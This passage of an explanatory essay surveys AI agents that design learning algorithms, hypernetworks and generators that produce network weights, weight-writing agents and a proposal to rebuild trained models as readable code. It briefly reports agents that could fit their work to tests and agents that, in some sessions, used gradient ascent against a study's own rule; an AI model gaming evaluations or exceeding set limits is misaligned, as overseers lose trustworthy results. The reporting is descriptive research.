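WOP-CFR was much worse than VAD-CFR on the four search games, but its exploitability on the other 14 was typically about 24 per cent lower. VAD-CFR's long wait before averaging made the most difference. Without it, exploitability on unfamiliar games rose about a hundredfold. But the 500-round wait fits the length of the test, in which every run lasted 1,000 rounds, and a run stopped after 400 rounds would produce no average strategy.

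The second family, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, builds a population of strategies. In each cycle a solver chooses a mixture of the existing strategies, and the algorithm adds the best reply to that mixture. AlphaEvolve rewrote the solver and produced SHOR-PSRO, which blended two ways of choosing the mixture and changed the blend over time. The researchers again reduced the result to a simpler version, PM-PSRO, which measures each strategy's payoff against the population's average before applying CFR's rule for turning totals into probabilities. It did slightly better on unfamiliar games. Both versions also beat the established solvers on thousands of randomly generated games with three to five players, which is stronger evidence of generality than success on a different-sized version of poker.

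Li and colleagues report a single search for each family, so nobody knows how often AlphaEvolve would find the same components again. They call their method "human-in-the-loop, not fully autonomous", because people had to judge which components to keep. That judgement contributed substantially, since the simplified algorithms generalised best.

### One system for architectures, data and learning rules

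*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name on three parts of AI development. The system adds a store of human knowledge to the loop. Before the search begins, the researchers fill this store with ideas and known pitfalls from published papers. In each round, the system retrieves a few relevant entries, a language model writes a new program, and a separate component turns the detailed results into a short report for later rounds.

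For architectures, the system looked for a replacement for attention that needs less computation. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares every piece of text with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline, keeps a compressed memory instead, and its computation grows only in proportion to length. Over 1,773 rounds, the system trained small models of about 20 million weights and retested promising designs at about 340 million, where 105 designs beat DeltaNet.

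Xu and colleagues trained five of the 105 designs at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01 on 16 tests, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a stronger human design. It beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the ten tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on the six that had not. Another of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.66 points on those six. All five let the content of the text determine how much each of several parallel pathways contributes. The system did not write the low-level code that makes such designs fast on chips, so their practical speed is unproven.

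The second search produced rules for cleaning training text. Models with 3 billion weights averaged 44.13 across 18 tests when trained on the cleaned text, up from 40.17 with the original text. This gain was larger than the gain from the new architectures, but it came from changing the training data, not the learning algorithm.

The third search started from GRPO, as POISE did. It ran for 300 rounds, testing candidates first on a model with 4 billion weights and then on one with 14 billion. Ten candidates beat GRPO in the first stage. Xu and colleagues report that three of them gave statistically significant improvements on the larger model across all the subjects they tested. The best raised the score on AMC, another American mathematics competition, from 67.5 to 80.0 and the score on the 2024 AIME from 20.0 to 31.7.

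One of the successful algorithms compares each answer with every other answer in its group and averages the differences in reward, after applying the tanh function to keep each difference between −1 and 1. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the result is a fixed multiple of r_i − μ, which is GRPO's advantage without the division by σ. A lone success among eight answers counts 2.65 times as much as a success in a group where half are right under GRPO, but 1.75 times as much under the new rule. The recommendation in POISE's diagnoses was the opposite, to make stronger updates from rare successes, yet the reported gains over GRPO were sizeable for both systems. Both could be right, because the models and the accompanying changes differed, but the conflict is a reason to trust the measured scores more than the explanations that come with them.

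### Running a whole training project

Other agents do more of the work of training a model but may change less of the learning algorithm. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. Its agent repeatedly edits the training program of a small language model, runs it and keeps the edits that help. Its best-known run reportedly included 650 to 700 experiments, and the gains on a smaller network carried over to a larger one. Searching on small networks is useful only if the results hold for the large ones people want to use.

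*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) worked with much larger models. Its system post-trained a 30-billion-weight model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Post-training is the further training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Over four rounds and several weeks, without human involvement, the system proposed changes to the data mix and training recipe, launched runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It also completed the process on models with 120 and 550 billion weights. The paper presents these larger runs only as evidence that the process can finish at that scale, not that its output is good, because there is no public human result to compare them against.

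*Athanor* (2026) compares agents' work with human work on a smaller model. In 104 hours, four agents trained the raw version of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, to the average level of Alibaba's own post-trained version. The agents could modify the training algorithm as well as build datasets and tune settings. Agents with this much control have many ways to fit their work to the tests, so the researchers kept one set of tests that the agents didn't know about. They also supplied starter code, screened the data for test questions and ran the evaluation themselves.

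An agent can also improve how it judges a training run. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), agents revised their diagnostic tools along with the training recipe, because a single validation score can hide what is going wrong. The system matched or beat human-engineered reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and software-engineering tasks. However, according to *AutoRL* (2026), a paper on a related system, EvoTrainer still relied on people to confirm each training launch and each promotion of a new version.

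Meta's hyperagents rewrite their own programs, including the part that proposes the rewrites, which makes them look more like Yudkowsky's seed AI than POISE does. A hyperagent's program is the code that surrounds a language model and controls what it does next. Rewriting this code can make the agent better at its tasks, perhaps including the design of learning algorithms, but it doesn't change the language model's weights or the procedure that produced them. POISE changes how another model learns without changing its own program.

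### What the agents achieved and what people supplied

| System | What the agent changed | Kind of achievement | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| POISE | How rewards become updates | New algorithm within a paradigm, with some tuning | GRPO, training code, problems, tests and score |
| AlphaEvolve | Three functions in CFR and the solvers in PSRO | New algorithm within a paradigm | Starting programs, the functions to rewrite, four games, and the final simplification |
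| ASI-Evolve | Attention layers and how rewards become updates | New algorithm within a paradigm | DeltaNet and GRPO, about 110 papers, tests and score |
| autoresearch | Training program of a small language model | Tuning or a new algorithm, depending on the edit | Starting program and measure of success |
| A-Evolve-Training | Data mix and training recipe | Mostly tuning | Pretrained models and computing clusters |

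None of these systems produced a new paradigm. The language models still learned by gradient descent. CFR does not use gradient descent, but people invented it in 2007. The systems also did not obtain a trained model's abilities without conventional training. Every candidate that changed how a language model learns had to go through a training run before anyone knew whether it worked.

To meet the algorithm-design threshold, an AI system must design useful new learning algorithms and do so without human direction. POISE, AlphaEvolve and ASI-Evolve arguably meet the first requirement, although their gains are modest and partly reflect the tests that guided the search. But for these systems, people chose a working baseline and the part of it to improve. A-Evolve-Training ran with no human in the loop, but the changes it describes are mostly to data and settings. Athanor's agents come closest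 to meeting both requirements, because they could rewrite the training algorithm and chose their own experiments. However, good data and well-chosen settings might be enough to match Alibaba's version without a new algorithm.

Xu and colleagues discuss the role of human knowledge more openly than most. They acknowledge that a search from scratch could consider a wider range of ideas, but say it would take far more time and computation. They loaded about 150 entries from 100 papers for the architecture search, and ten papers published after GRPO for the reinforcement-learning search. They traced 51.7 per cent of all the architectures to this stored knowledge and 38.2 per cent to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed the remaining 10.1 per cent as novel. Among the 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet, the share traced to earlier experiments rose to 44.8 per cent and the novel share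 fell to 6.6 per cent, about seven designs. The system was therefore learning from its own results, but its novel designs succeeded less often than the rest.

They also argue that the stored knowledge speeds up the start of a search without limiting what it can eventually find, and that the system would still work, more slowly, in a field with no such knowledge. As evidence, they report that when they removed the store, the system recovered after a slow start. The task in that experiment was a geometry puzzle, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and each attempt took minutes at most. Testing an architecture takes hours of training, so a slow start would take far longer. Removing the store also doesn't remove what the language model learned from its training text, which probably includes many of the same papers.

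## Obtaining a network's weights without training it

POISE tested only 64 learning algorithms because scoring each one required training a language model. An AI system that could write good weights directly would avoid that training, and might not need a better learning algorithm. Several methods already produce working weights without running gradient descent on the network that will use them. They range from an exact formula that works only for very simple models to language-model agents that write small networks number by number.

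### Solving for the weights

The one-weight model, y = wx, is the ideal case. The error is lowest where its slope is zero, and the slope is the average of 2x(wx − y) over the data points. Setting that to zero gives

w × (sum of x²) = sum of xy

For the three earlier data points, this equation becomes 14w = 28, so a single division gives w = 2 without any gradient descent. Mathematicians call this kind of answer a closed-form solution.

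The method works because the prediction is proportional to w, so the error is a parabola and its slope is a straight line that crosses zero once. The same reasoning holds for any number of weights, as long as the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. A model with d weights gives d linear equations, which a computer can solve in roughly d³ operations. This is easy for a thousand weights, but a billion would take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the training computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

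A second layer causes a different problem. Suppose the model multiplies x by a and then by b, so that y = abx. The error becomes (14/3)(ab − 2)², and its slopes are

- with respect to a: (28/3) × b × (ab − 2)
- with respect to b: (28/3) × a × (ab − 2)

Both slopes are zero whenever ab = 2, so a = 1 with b = 2 is as good as a = 4 with b = 0.5. They are also zero when a and b are both 0, where the error is 18.67, so a zero slope no longer identifies the best weights.

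This example is still easy, because only the product ab matters. Real networks have a non-linear function between the layers, often one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unknown weights then determine which neurons are active on each example, so the equations for finding the weights change with the weights themselves. Nobody knows a general formula for the best weights of a deep network, so engineers search for good ones step by step.

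A partial solution is to set the weights of the early layers some other way and solve only for the last layer, which is linear. *Neural Architect* (2025), a personal project, tried this and similar constructions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a language model choosing the design. Its best network with eight hidden neurons and no gradient descent classified 92.31 per cent of the test digits correctly, against 92.5 per cent for a conventionally trained network of that size. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the result. Extra neurons helped much less than they do in conventional training. Gradient-free networks with 96 to 512 neurons reached roughly 90 to 93 per cent, while gradient descent reached 95.6 per cent with only 16. *Neural Architect* reports that its most efficient networks came from closed-form calculations on the data, not from weights that the language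 model chose directly.

### Networks that generate weights

Where no formula for the weights exists, a neural network might learn to approximate them from the data. A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Given the three data points, an ideal hypernetwork would output the sum of xy divided by the sum of x².

GHN-2, which Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, introduced, took in an architecture and output all of its weights. The input was a graph whose nodes were operations and whose edges showed how data flowed between them. The researchers chose the hypernetwork's own weights, θ, to minimise

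sum over architectures a and images x of Loss(network a with weights H(a; θ), on image x)

In each training step, the hypernetwork H generated weights for eight architectures, the resulting networks classified a batch of images, and gradient descent adjusted H's parameters θ to reduce the networks' errors. The team drew these architectures from a set of a million and never trained any of them individually.

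On architectures it had not seen, GHN-2's weights averaged 66.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images that AutoML-Zero also used. Networks trained for five passes through the data averaged 69.2 per cent, and those trained for 50 passes averaged 88.5 per cent. GHN-2 could therefore replace roughly the first five passes of training in a fraction of a second. It did badly on unusual designs. Its weights for a vision transformer scored 11.4 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, its weights for the standard classifier ResNet-50 put the right label among the top five guesses for 5.3 per cent of images, against 92.9 per cent after full training.

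Later work aimed at larger networks. *LoGAH* (2024) trained a hypernetwork on small architectures to predict weights for transformers with up to 774 million parameters. But *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin et al., 2025) reports that weights from hypernetworks often perform worse than trained ones, so researchers mainly use them to give training a better starting point or to compare architectures.

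A second type of generator imitates finished networks, much as an image generator imitates photographs. For *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) first trained 100 networks with the same architecture on the same task, each from a different random start. They treated each network as a long list of numbers, x₁, and paired it with a list of random noise, x₀. Points on the line between the two have the form

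x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. The generator learned to take in such a point and output the direction from noise to network, x₁ − x₀. To make a new network, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own directions in small steps until t = 1.

The order of neurons complicates this. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but its list of numbers changes. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried rearranging the neurons of all 100 networks to match a reference network. This helped when the generator was small and made little difference when it was large.

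DeepWeightFlow's networks performed nearly as well as trained ones, whereas the ResNet-50 with GHN-2's weights fell far short:

| Generator | Network | Task | Trained | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHN-2 | ResNet-50, 24 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 58.6% |
| DeepWeightFlow | Three-layer network | MNIST | 96.32% | 96.17% |
| DeepWeightFlow | ResNet-18, 11 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.55% |
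| DeepWeightFlow | Small vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 83.30% | 83.07% |
| DeepWeightFlow | BERT, a language model with 118 million weights | Predicting review ratings (rank correlation) | 0.790 | 0.791 |

A ResNet-18 takes a second or two to generate and a BERT about 22 seconds, according to a summary for general readers by Gupta and Biggs (2026). The generated ResNet-18 performs little better than chance until the researchers use a sample of real data to recompute its running averages, which depend on the images it processes.

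### Whether the generators copy

High accuracy is weak evidence that a generator can produce new networks, because one that only copied its stored examples would also score well. Zeng and colleagues tested four earlier generators for copying. They measured the distance from each generated network to the nearest stored one and compared it with the distances among the stored networks. For HyperDiffusion, which generates small networks that encode three-dimensional shapes, 94.4 per cent of the outputs were within a distance of 10 of a stored network, although no two stored networks were closer than 50 to each other.

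Adding random noise to a stored network is a trivial alternative to using a generator. For three of the four generators tested, the noisy copies were about as accurate as the generated networks and made equally unusual mistakes. The fourth, p-diff, did better than noise, but its outputs clustered around the average of the stored weights, and averaging 16 stored networks gave nearly the same result.

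One of the four, G.pt, takes in a network's current weights and a target error, and outputs improved weights. It passed a test for copying when it was introduced. *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022) reported that, on two of its three tasks, every output was closer to a network from the same unseen training run than to any of the millions of networks in the training set. Zeng and colleagues used a stricter comparison, which considered every reordering of the neurons in the training set's networks, and found close matches.

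Gupta and colleagues later designed DeepWeightFlow with this criticism in mind. It learns from 100 networks, each trained separately, and on MNIST the networks it generated made different mistakes from stored networks with noise added. It is less clear that the larger generated networks are new. To make ResNet-18 manageable, the team compressed each list of 11 million weights to 99 numbers, which is enough to describe every difference among 100 networks. Expanding the generator's 99 numbers therefore always produces a weighted blend of the 100 stored networks, apart from the recomputed averages. The blend may be one that no training run would have reached, but it can't contain anything absent from all 100. DeepWeightFlow also needs a new set of trained networks for each task, and the team got poor results when they tried to cover several architectures and tasks with one generator.

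### Adapters for language models

Generators are more useful when most of the network already exists. Engineers often specialise a language model by adding a small correction to its weights and leaving the originals alone. The usual form is a LoRA adapter (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536. A hypernetwork can output that many.

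In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork on 479 tasks to turn a written description of a task into an adapter for a language model with 7 billion weights. On ten benchmarks not used in training, the generated adapters raised the model's average score from 55.8 to 67.7. A single conventional adapter trained on all 479 tasks together reached 66.3, so most of the gain did not depend on the description. On grade-school mathematics, the generated adapter scored 45.8, below both the shared adapter's 47.5 and the 53.5 of an adapter trained for that benchmark.

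Charakorn and colleagues also trained a version to reproduce finished adapters rather than to perform well on tasks. It matched the average score of the nine adapters it had learned from, but it failed on unfamiliar tasks. Adapters for similar tasks can have very different weights, so a version trained to imitate those weights learns little about what the tasks have in common.

Doc-to-LoRA takes in a document instead of a task description. The usual way to put a document into a model's weights is context distillation, in which the model learns to answer without the document as it would have answered with it. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, this training minimises

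KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_c(y | x) )

The first probability comes from the original model with the document in its context, the second comes from the adapted model without it, and KL measures how far apart they are. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork with 309 million weights to output an adapter that makes this gap small for any document. They trained it on a very large collection of documents and generated questions.

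On 100 reading-comprehension examples, a model with 2 billion weights and a generated adapter achieved 87 per cent of the score that the same model achieved with the document in view. Generating the adapter took less than a tenth of a second. Ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions reached 65 per cent and took over ten minutes per document. Distilling on the exact test question reached 99 per cent in about nine seconds, but in normal use nobody knows the question in advance.

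Unlike GHN-2, Doc-to-LoRA is itself a learning algorithm, because it turns new data into a changed model. People designed it, and it relies on the existing model's command of language. It also has side effects. *Doc-to-Atom* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that earlier document-to-adapter methods recall long documents less well and interfere with answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the hypernetwork has learned to assume that every later question concerns the document.

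*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that conventionally trained adapters for different documents change the model in nearly unrelated directions, while generated ones change it in similar directions and concentrate their effect in fewer directions. The generated adapters are therefore not simply good approximations of what training would produce. Researchers have nonetheless extended the method quickly. *vSFT* (2026) describes versions for code repositories and for agents' skills, and itself uses generated adapters to update an agent's weights in response to spoken-style feedback from a supervisor.

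### Compiling a program into weights

When somebody already knows the algorithm that a network should carry out, a compiler can translate it into weights. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into working transformers. *TracrBench* (2024) includes a sorting program that shows how this works. To sort the list 3, 1, 2, the program

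1. compares every number with every other and marks the smaller ones, which is a job for attention;
2. counts the marks for each number, giving 2 for the 3, 0 for the 1 and 1 for the 2;
3. uses each count as that number's new position, which gives 1, 2, 3.

The compiler gives each intermediate result its own direction in the network's internal space, so the results don't interfere with each other, and assigns each operation to a layer. Operations on single items, such as checking whether a number is prime, become weights in the layers between attention steps. *ALTA* (2024) presents a later language and compiler that also allow loops.

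Compiled transformers do exactly what their programs specify, without training. Researchers built them mainly as test cases for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that because a compiled network's algorithm is known, researchers can use it to check whether an interpretability tool gives the right explanation. The weights look unlike those of trained networks, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses an extra step to convert them into weights with a more natural distribution.

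Language models can write these programs. *TracrBench* contains 121 that GPT-4 generated, although the programming language's constraints make even familiar algorithms awkward to write. Attaching a compiled algorithm to a large language model is harder, because the two represent information differently. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) did this by training the language model, layer by layer, to imitate the compiled network, so the last step still required conventional training. A compiler also needs a program as input, and nobody has a program for most of what a language model does.

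### Weights that agents write by hand

An agent can also skip the programming language and write the numbers itself. In noughts and crosses, for instance, suppose that m₁ and m₂ are 1 if the player holds the first and second squares of the top row, and e₃ is 1 if the third is empty. The neuron

max(0, m₁ + m₂ + e₃ − 2)

outputs 1 exactly when the third square wins the game. A strong connection from this neuron to "play square three" makes the network take the win. Nobody has to train it, because the rules of the game determine what its weights should be.

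*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports ten game-playing networks that a large language model wrote without gradient descent, random search, or any cycle of writing weights, testing them and revising them. The paper's definition excludes these methods because they all use the network's behaviour to choose its next weights, but it allows solving a game by exhaustive search beforehand and storing the answers. Some networks have extra neurons that each recognise a single position where general rules would choose the wrong move. Such neurons could cover all 5,478 reachable positions in noughts and crosses, but not the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions in Go.

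*WeightBench* (2026) tests agents on a wider range of tasks. The strongest models took a network whose weights were all zero and wrote weights that let it play a game, without ever running it. But no agent came close to gradient descent at repairing a language model. The agents were also poor at compressing a network without data and at telling impossible edits from difficult ones.

Weights written directly by a language model can work outside a simulation. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), language models repaired two steering networks and wrote two more from scratch, and all four steered a real tractor along a test path without anyone intervening. One repaired network came within about 1 centimetre of the accuracy of pure pursuit, a standard steering rule, and the weakest of the four came within about 9 centimetres. The paper treats gradient descent as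 a complement to this method, with the language model finding a structure that works and gradient descent then refining all the weights.

In the most ambitious attempt, *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 gave an existing language model new abilities by writing circuits into its weights for tasks such as addition and evaluating logical expressions. The agents worked from a manual and, in the second of two stages, had up to 12 hours per session. For three of the five tasks in that stage, the agent only had to implement a design found in earlier sessions. For the other two, it designed the circuit itself.

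No agent ran backpropagation through the language model or fitted weights to the answers of example problems. But the agents set some numbers with small numerical searches rather than by reasoning, using the model's vocabulary or its internal activity on text. In 13 of the 55 sessions, the search used gradient ascent, which the paper acknowledges broke the letter of its own rule. Setting weights with such searches is closer to engineering with measurements than to writing weights from first principles, and it is also a more plausible way to edit a large network.

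Success on small tasks shows that the right weights exist. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, and he lists trained and hand-coded entries separately. He describes a hand-coded entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not gradient descent would find those weights. In the first round, two coding agents trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and other entrants have since built much smaller ones.

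### Whether the training has only moved

Most of these methods avoid training one network by training another beforehand. This table shows where the learning took place.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Learning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form solution | Labelled data | Weights of a linear model | None |
| GHN-2 | An architecture | All weights, for one dataset | Gradient descent on a hypernetwork |
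| DeepWeightFlow | Random noise | All weights, for one task and architecture | 100 training runs, then training of the generator |
| Text-to-LoRA | A task description | An adapter | Gradient descent on 479 tasks |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A document | An adapter | Gradient descent on a very large set of documents |
| Tracr | A program | All weights of a transformer | None, if a person writes the program |
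| Weight-writing agents | A specification, sometimes with measurements | A small network or circuit | Conventional training of the agent's language model |

A rough calculation for GHN-2 shows how much this matters. Its training involved up to 300 passes through the images with eight architectures at a time, or 2,400 architecture-passes. Conventional training needs about five passes to give one network similar accuracy. GHN-2 would therefore have to supply weights for roughly 480 networks before it saved any passes, and all of them would have mediocre accuracy. (The estimate ignores differences in network size and the cost of running the hypernetwork itself.)

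DeepWeightFlow is harder to justify, since its users must train 100 good networks before it can generate another for the same task. It makes sense only for someone who wants a large, varied collection of them. Doc-to-LoRA is much easier to justify, because its users may want to add thousands of different documents and each adapter takes a fraction of a second instead of minutes. The initial training can still require a lot of compute. *SHINE* (2026), a competing system, trains its hypernetwork in the same two stages as a language model, general pretraining and then instruction tuning.

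For agents, the relevant training is the language model's own. Developers would have paid for that anyway, so asking the model to write a network adds little cost. The objection does rule out the stronger claim that weight-writing agents have made conventional training unnecessary. An agent can write a noughts-and-crosses network partly because its language model learned about games, neurons and arithmetic through gradient descent on a vast amount of text.

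### Whether reasoning can replace gradients

Some sceptics argue that no designer, however able, could bypass gradient descent. A gradient measures how each weight affects the error on particular examples, and they think nobody can get that information without running the computation or an equivalent one. They add that the computation needs feedback on how well the network does on real inputs, so they find it implausible that a system could predict good updates without that feedback.

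Optimists answer that AI systems could learn to predict the effect of editing weights, much as they learned to predict how proteins fold, and could then build circuits for new abilities directly. They argue that working out a protein's shape without simulating the forces between its atoms sounds just as fanciful. A third group accepts that direct editing is possible but doubts that it would use less computing power than fine-tuning. They argue that when machines had to learn something people can already do, more computation has usually worked better than careful thought about how to do the task.

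The dispute combines a claim about computation with a claim about data, and the one-weight model separates them. The slope of its error can be written as

slope = (2/3) × (14w − 28)

The data affect this only through two numbers, the sum of x² (14) and the sum of xy (28). Anyone who has them can calculate every step of gradient descent from any starting point, or go straight to w = 28/14 = 2, without looking at the examples. The sceptics are therefore wrong about computation here, since a much shorter calculation gives the same answer, but they are right about data, since the formula y = wx alone doesn't determine these sums. If the points were (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9), for example, the second number would be 42.

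Nobody has found such a compact summary for deep networks, but Doc-to-LoRA is evidence that partial shortcuts exist. It replaces many gradient steps with one pass through a hypernetwork and keeps most of their benefit, but it still needs the document as input. Similarly, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, avoids simulating the physics, but it learned from a large archive of laboratory-measured structures and takes in the protein's sequence, which largely determines the shape. By contrast, a request for "a network that knows medicine" contains far too little information to determine a network's weights.

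Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long document, generated an adapter from the document, and asked the model for the number without showing it the text. The model answered almost perfectly for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens (pieces of text), five times as many as it could normally read at once. Because the number is an arbitrary one of 10,000 possibilities, a hypernetwork with no access to the text would be right once in 10,000 attempts, however good its reasoning.

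A language model's weights must hold an enormous number of facts, such as what words mean in each language, who wrote which book and which drugs interact. They also hold regularities that nobody has stated, such as which phrasing sounds natural in a letter of condolence. None of this follows from logic or from the network's design. Hand-written weights have worked for tasks such as addition, noughts and crosses and steering a tractor, where a short specification largely determines the right behaviour. This difference probably helps explain why *WeightBench*'s agents could write a game-playing network but could not match gradient descent at repairing a language model. Physical devices raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that used its knowledge of optics to reduce a light-based network to a few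 meaningful parameters. The agent still had to tune those parameters on the hardware, because only measurement could show how the device departed from its design.

An agent that wrote all of a language model's weights could draw on facts in its own weights, but those facts came from conventional training, and a model built only from them would know little that the agent did not. Further knowledge would have to come from documents, experiments or other records of the world. The agent would still have to process a great deal of this data, and it would save computing power only if its method of turning data into weights needed less than gradient descent does.

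## Rewriting a trained model as ordinary program code

An agent that writes a network's weights number by number produces something people can barely read. Code is more natural for a language model, because its training text contains a great deal of it. A plain-code model is a readable program that does what a trained network does, without learned weights. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposed that language models could write such programs to replace trained networks. Segerie and Gédéon, of the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, call the idea speculative and their own argument armchair reasoning.

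### How the procedure works

Where conventional training adjusts a network's weights, the proposed method has a language model edit the program. Each edit takes the form of a pull request, the software industry's term for a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the program. The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. People or a language model write a simple first version.
2. The program attempts its task, in a simulation if real mistakes would be costly.
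3. A language model works out what went wrong and drafts a change to the code.
4. Language models review the change, and automatic tests check each part of the program separately.
5. A change that passes joins the program, and the cycle starts again.
6. People audit the whole program, remove any abilities they don't want, and release a version that does no further learning.

For a Go-playing program, Segerie and Gédéon suggest using KataGo, an existing neural-network player, as the teacher. KataGo would flag the moves that lost a game and supply better ones, one language model would explain why they were better, and another would turn the explanation into code.

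This cycle is itself a learning algorithm in the wide sense. The possible programs serve as the architecture, the tests supply the objective, and the language model's edits are the update rule. If the cycle could produce general abilities, it would be a new paradigm, even though people designed it and the finished program need not be able to learn.

Some readers of the post doubted the review step. One pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and concluded that reviewers could rule out malicious code only by ruling out every bug. One suggestion in the same discussion was to strictly limit what the code may contain, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory does for its own programmers. Another reader thought AI companies already planned to have a confined language model help with safety work. The authors agreed their method could serve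 such a plan, but said the method's distinctive feature was a system of many specialised parts whose interactions people can see.

### A prototype that recognises flowers

Segerie and Gédéon expect some tasks to be too hard for plain code at first, so they also allow hybrids, in which small trained networks handle narrow tasks and readable structure connects them. They tried this on a category of photographs that consists mostly of daisies. They divided the flower into petals, disk, leaf and stem, and cut the photographs into segments with existing software. Language models were too unreliable at sorting the segments, so they sorted them by hand. They then trained a network of 960 weights to recognise each part, with about 90 per cent accuracy. A network of 25 weights combined petals and disk into a flower-head detector, and another combined the flower head with the leaf and stem.

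The hybrid was right 76 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. A single conventional network with fewer than 1,000 weights scored 92 per cent. The hybrid had about 3,900 weights, so its readable structure reduced accuracy without making the model smaller. Its parts were still interchangeable, and replacing the petal detector with a separately trained one barely changed accuracy.

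Every component of the prototype that examined pixels was still a conventionally trained network. It tested whether people can divide a recognition task into parts, but not whether a language model can write those parts as code. In a separate trial, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a scheme of visual features and extended it to fit each new picture. The scheme grew in proportion to the number of pictures, so it would become unmanageable for a large collection unless the model regularly simplified it.

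### The conjecture of a liberation speed

In a comment under the post, Segerie and Gédéon suggest that there may be a "liberation speed", a model generation n at which GPT-n could directly code a GPT-p with p greater than n. AI development would then no longer need deep learning.

The same comment lists things that GPT-6 might be able to code, from a transparent program for screening CVs, through the software of a household robot, up to equivalents of GPT-4, GPT-6 and finally GPT-7. If GPT-6 could code an equivalent of GPT-7, the liberation speed would be 6 or lower. The authors don't calculate n, but they think the work could begin before GPT-7 because people could help. They think it is possible, with a lot of human guidance and many rounds of revision, to take GPT-5 apart and rebuild it as a hybrid about as capable as GPT-2. With GPT-5's help, people might then improve the hybrid to the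 level of GPT-3.

Rebuilding a weaker model falls well short of liberation. Let c(n) be the strongest generation that GPT-n could reproduce in code. Liberation requires c(n) > n, but the guess about GPT-5 puts c(5) at about 2. If c rises by one with each generation, the gap of three never closes. If it rises by two, then c(8) = 8 and c(9) = 10, so GPT-9 would be the first to reach liberation. For GPT-6 to reach it, c would have to jump from 2 to at least 7 in a single generation. Generation numbers are only product names, so this arithmetic can't be used to predict dates. But it shows that steady progress in writing plain-code models isn't enough unless c rises by more than one per generation.

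For c to overtake n, a program of manageable size must exist. Segerie and Gédéon regard this as the central uncertainty. They call it "non-connectionism scalability", meaning how far general, human-like performance depends on densely connected networks and how far a system of separate, explainable parts could match it. They argue that the program need not be impossibly large. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to Apple's macOS.

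They also expect enough labour to be available, citing a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, three times what they estimate Google's engineers have put into its software. But concepts interact, and ten million of them form about 50 trillion pairs. A program that handled even a tiny fraction of those pairs as special cases would be far longer than the estimate allows.

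The stronger system would also need abilities that its writer lacks. As with hand-written weights, these would have to come from new data or from a better way of using the same knowledge. The writer must also be able to tell when a change has helped, which is easy if the program wins more games of chess but much harder if its essays are only slightly better.

### Stockfish, the backflip and other precedents

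Stockfish, a chess program, is the authors' main example of plain code that kept improving. It played far better than any human without deep learning until 2020, and its developers used an automatic system to test each proposed change. Between its first and tenth versions its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 on the Elo scale, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. On that scale, a player with a lead of d points should score

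1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, so a lead of 780 corresponds to about 99 per cent. Segerie and Gédéon infer that a program can become superhuman without growing out of control.

The inference is sound for chess, where the rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and a fast computer can examine millions of positions. Much of Stockfish's strength comes from that search, which takes few lines to write. Counting lines also leaves out improvements to the numbers in them, such as how much a bishop is worth in a given position. In 2020 the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, which suggests that hand-written evaluation had become a limitation.

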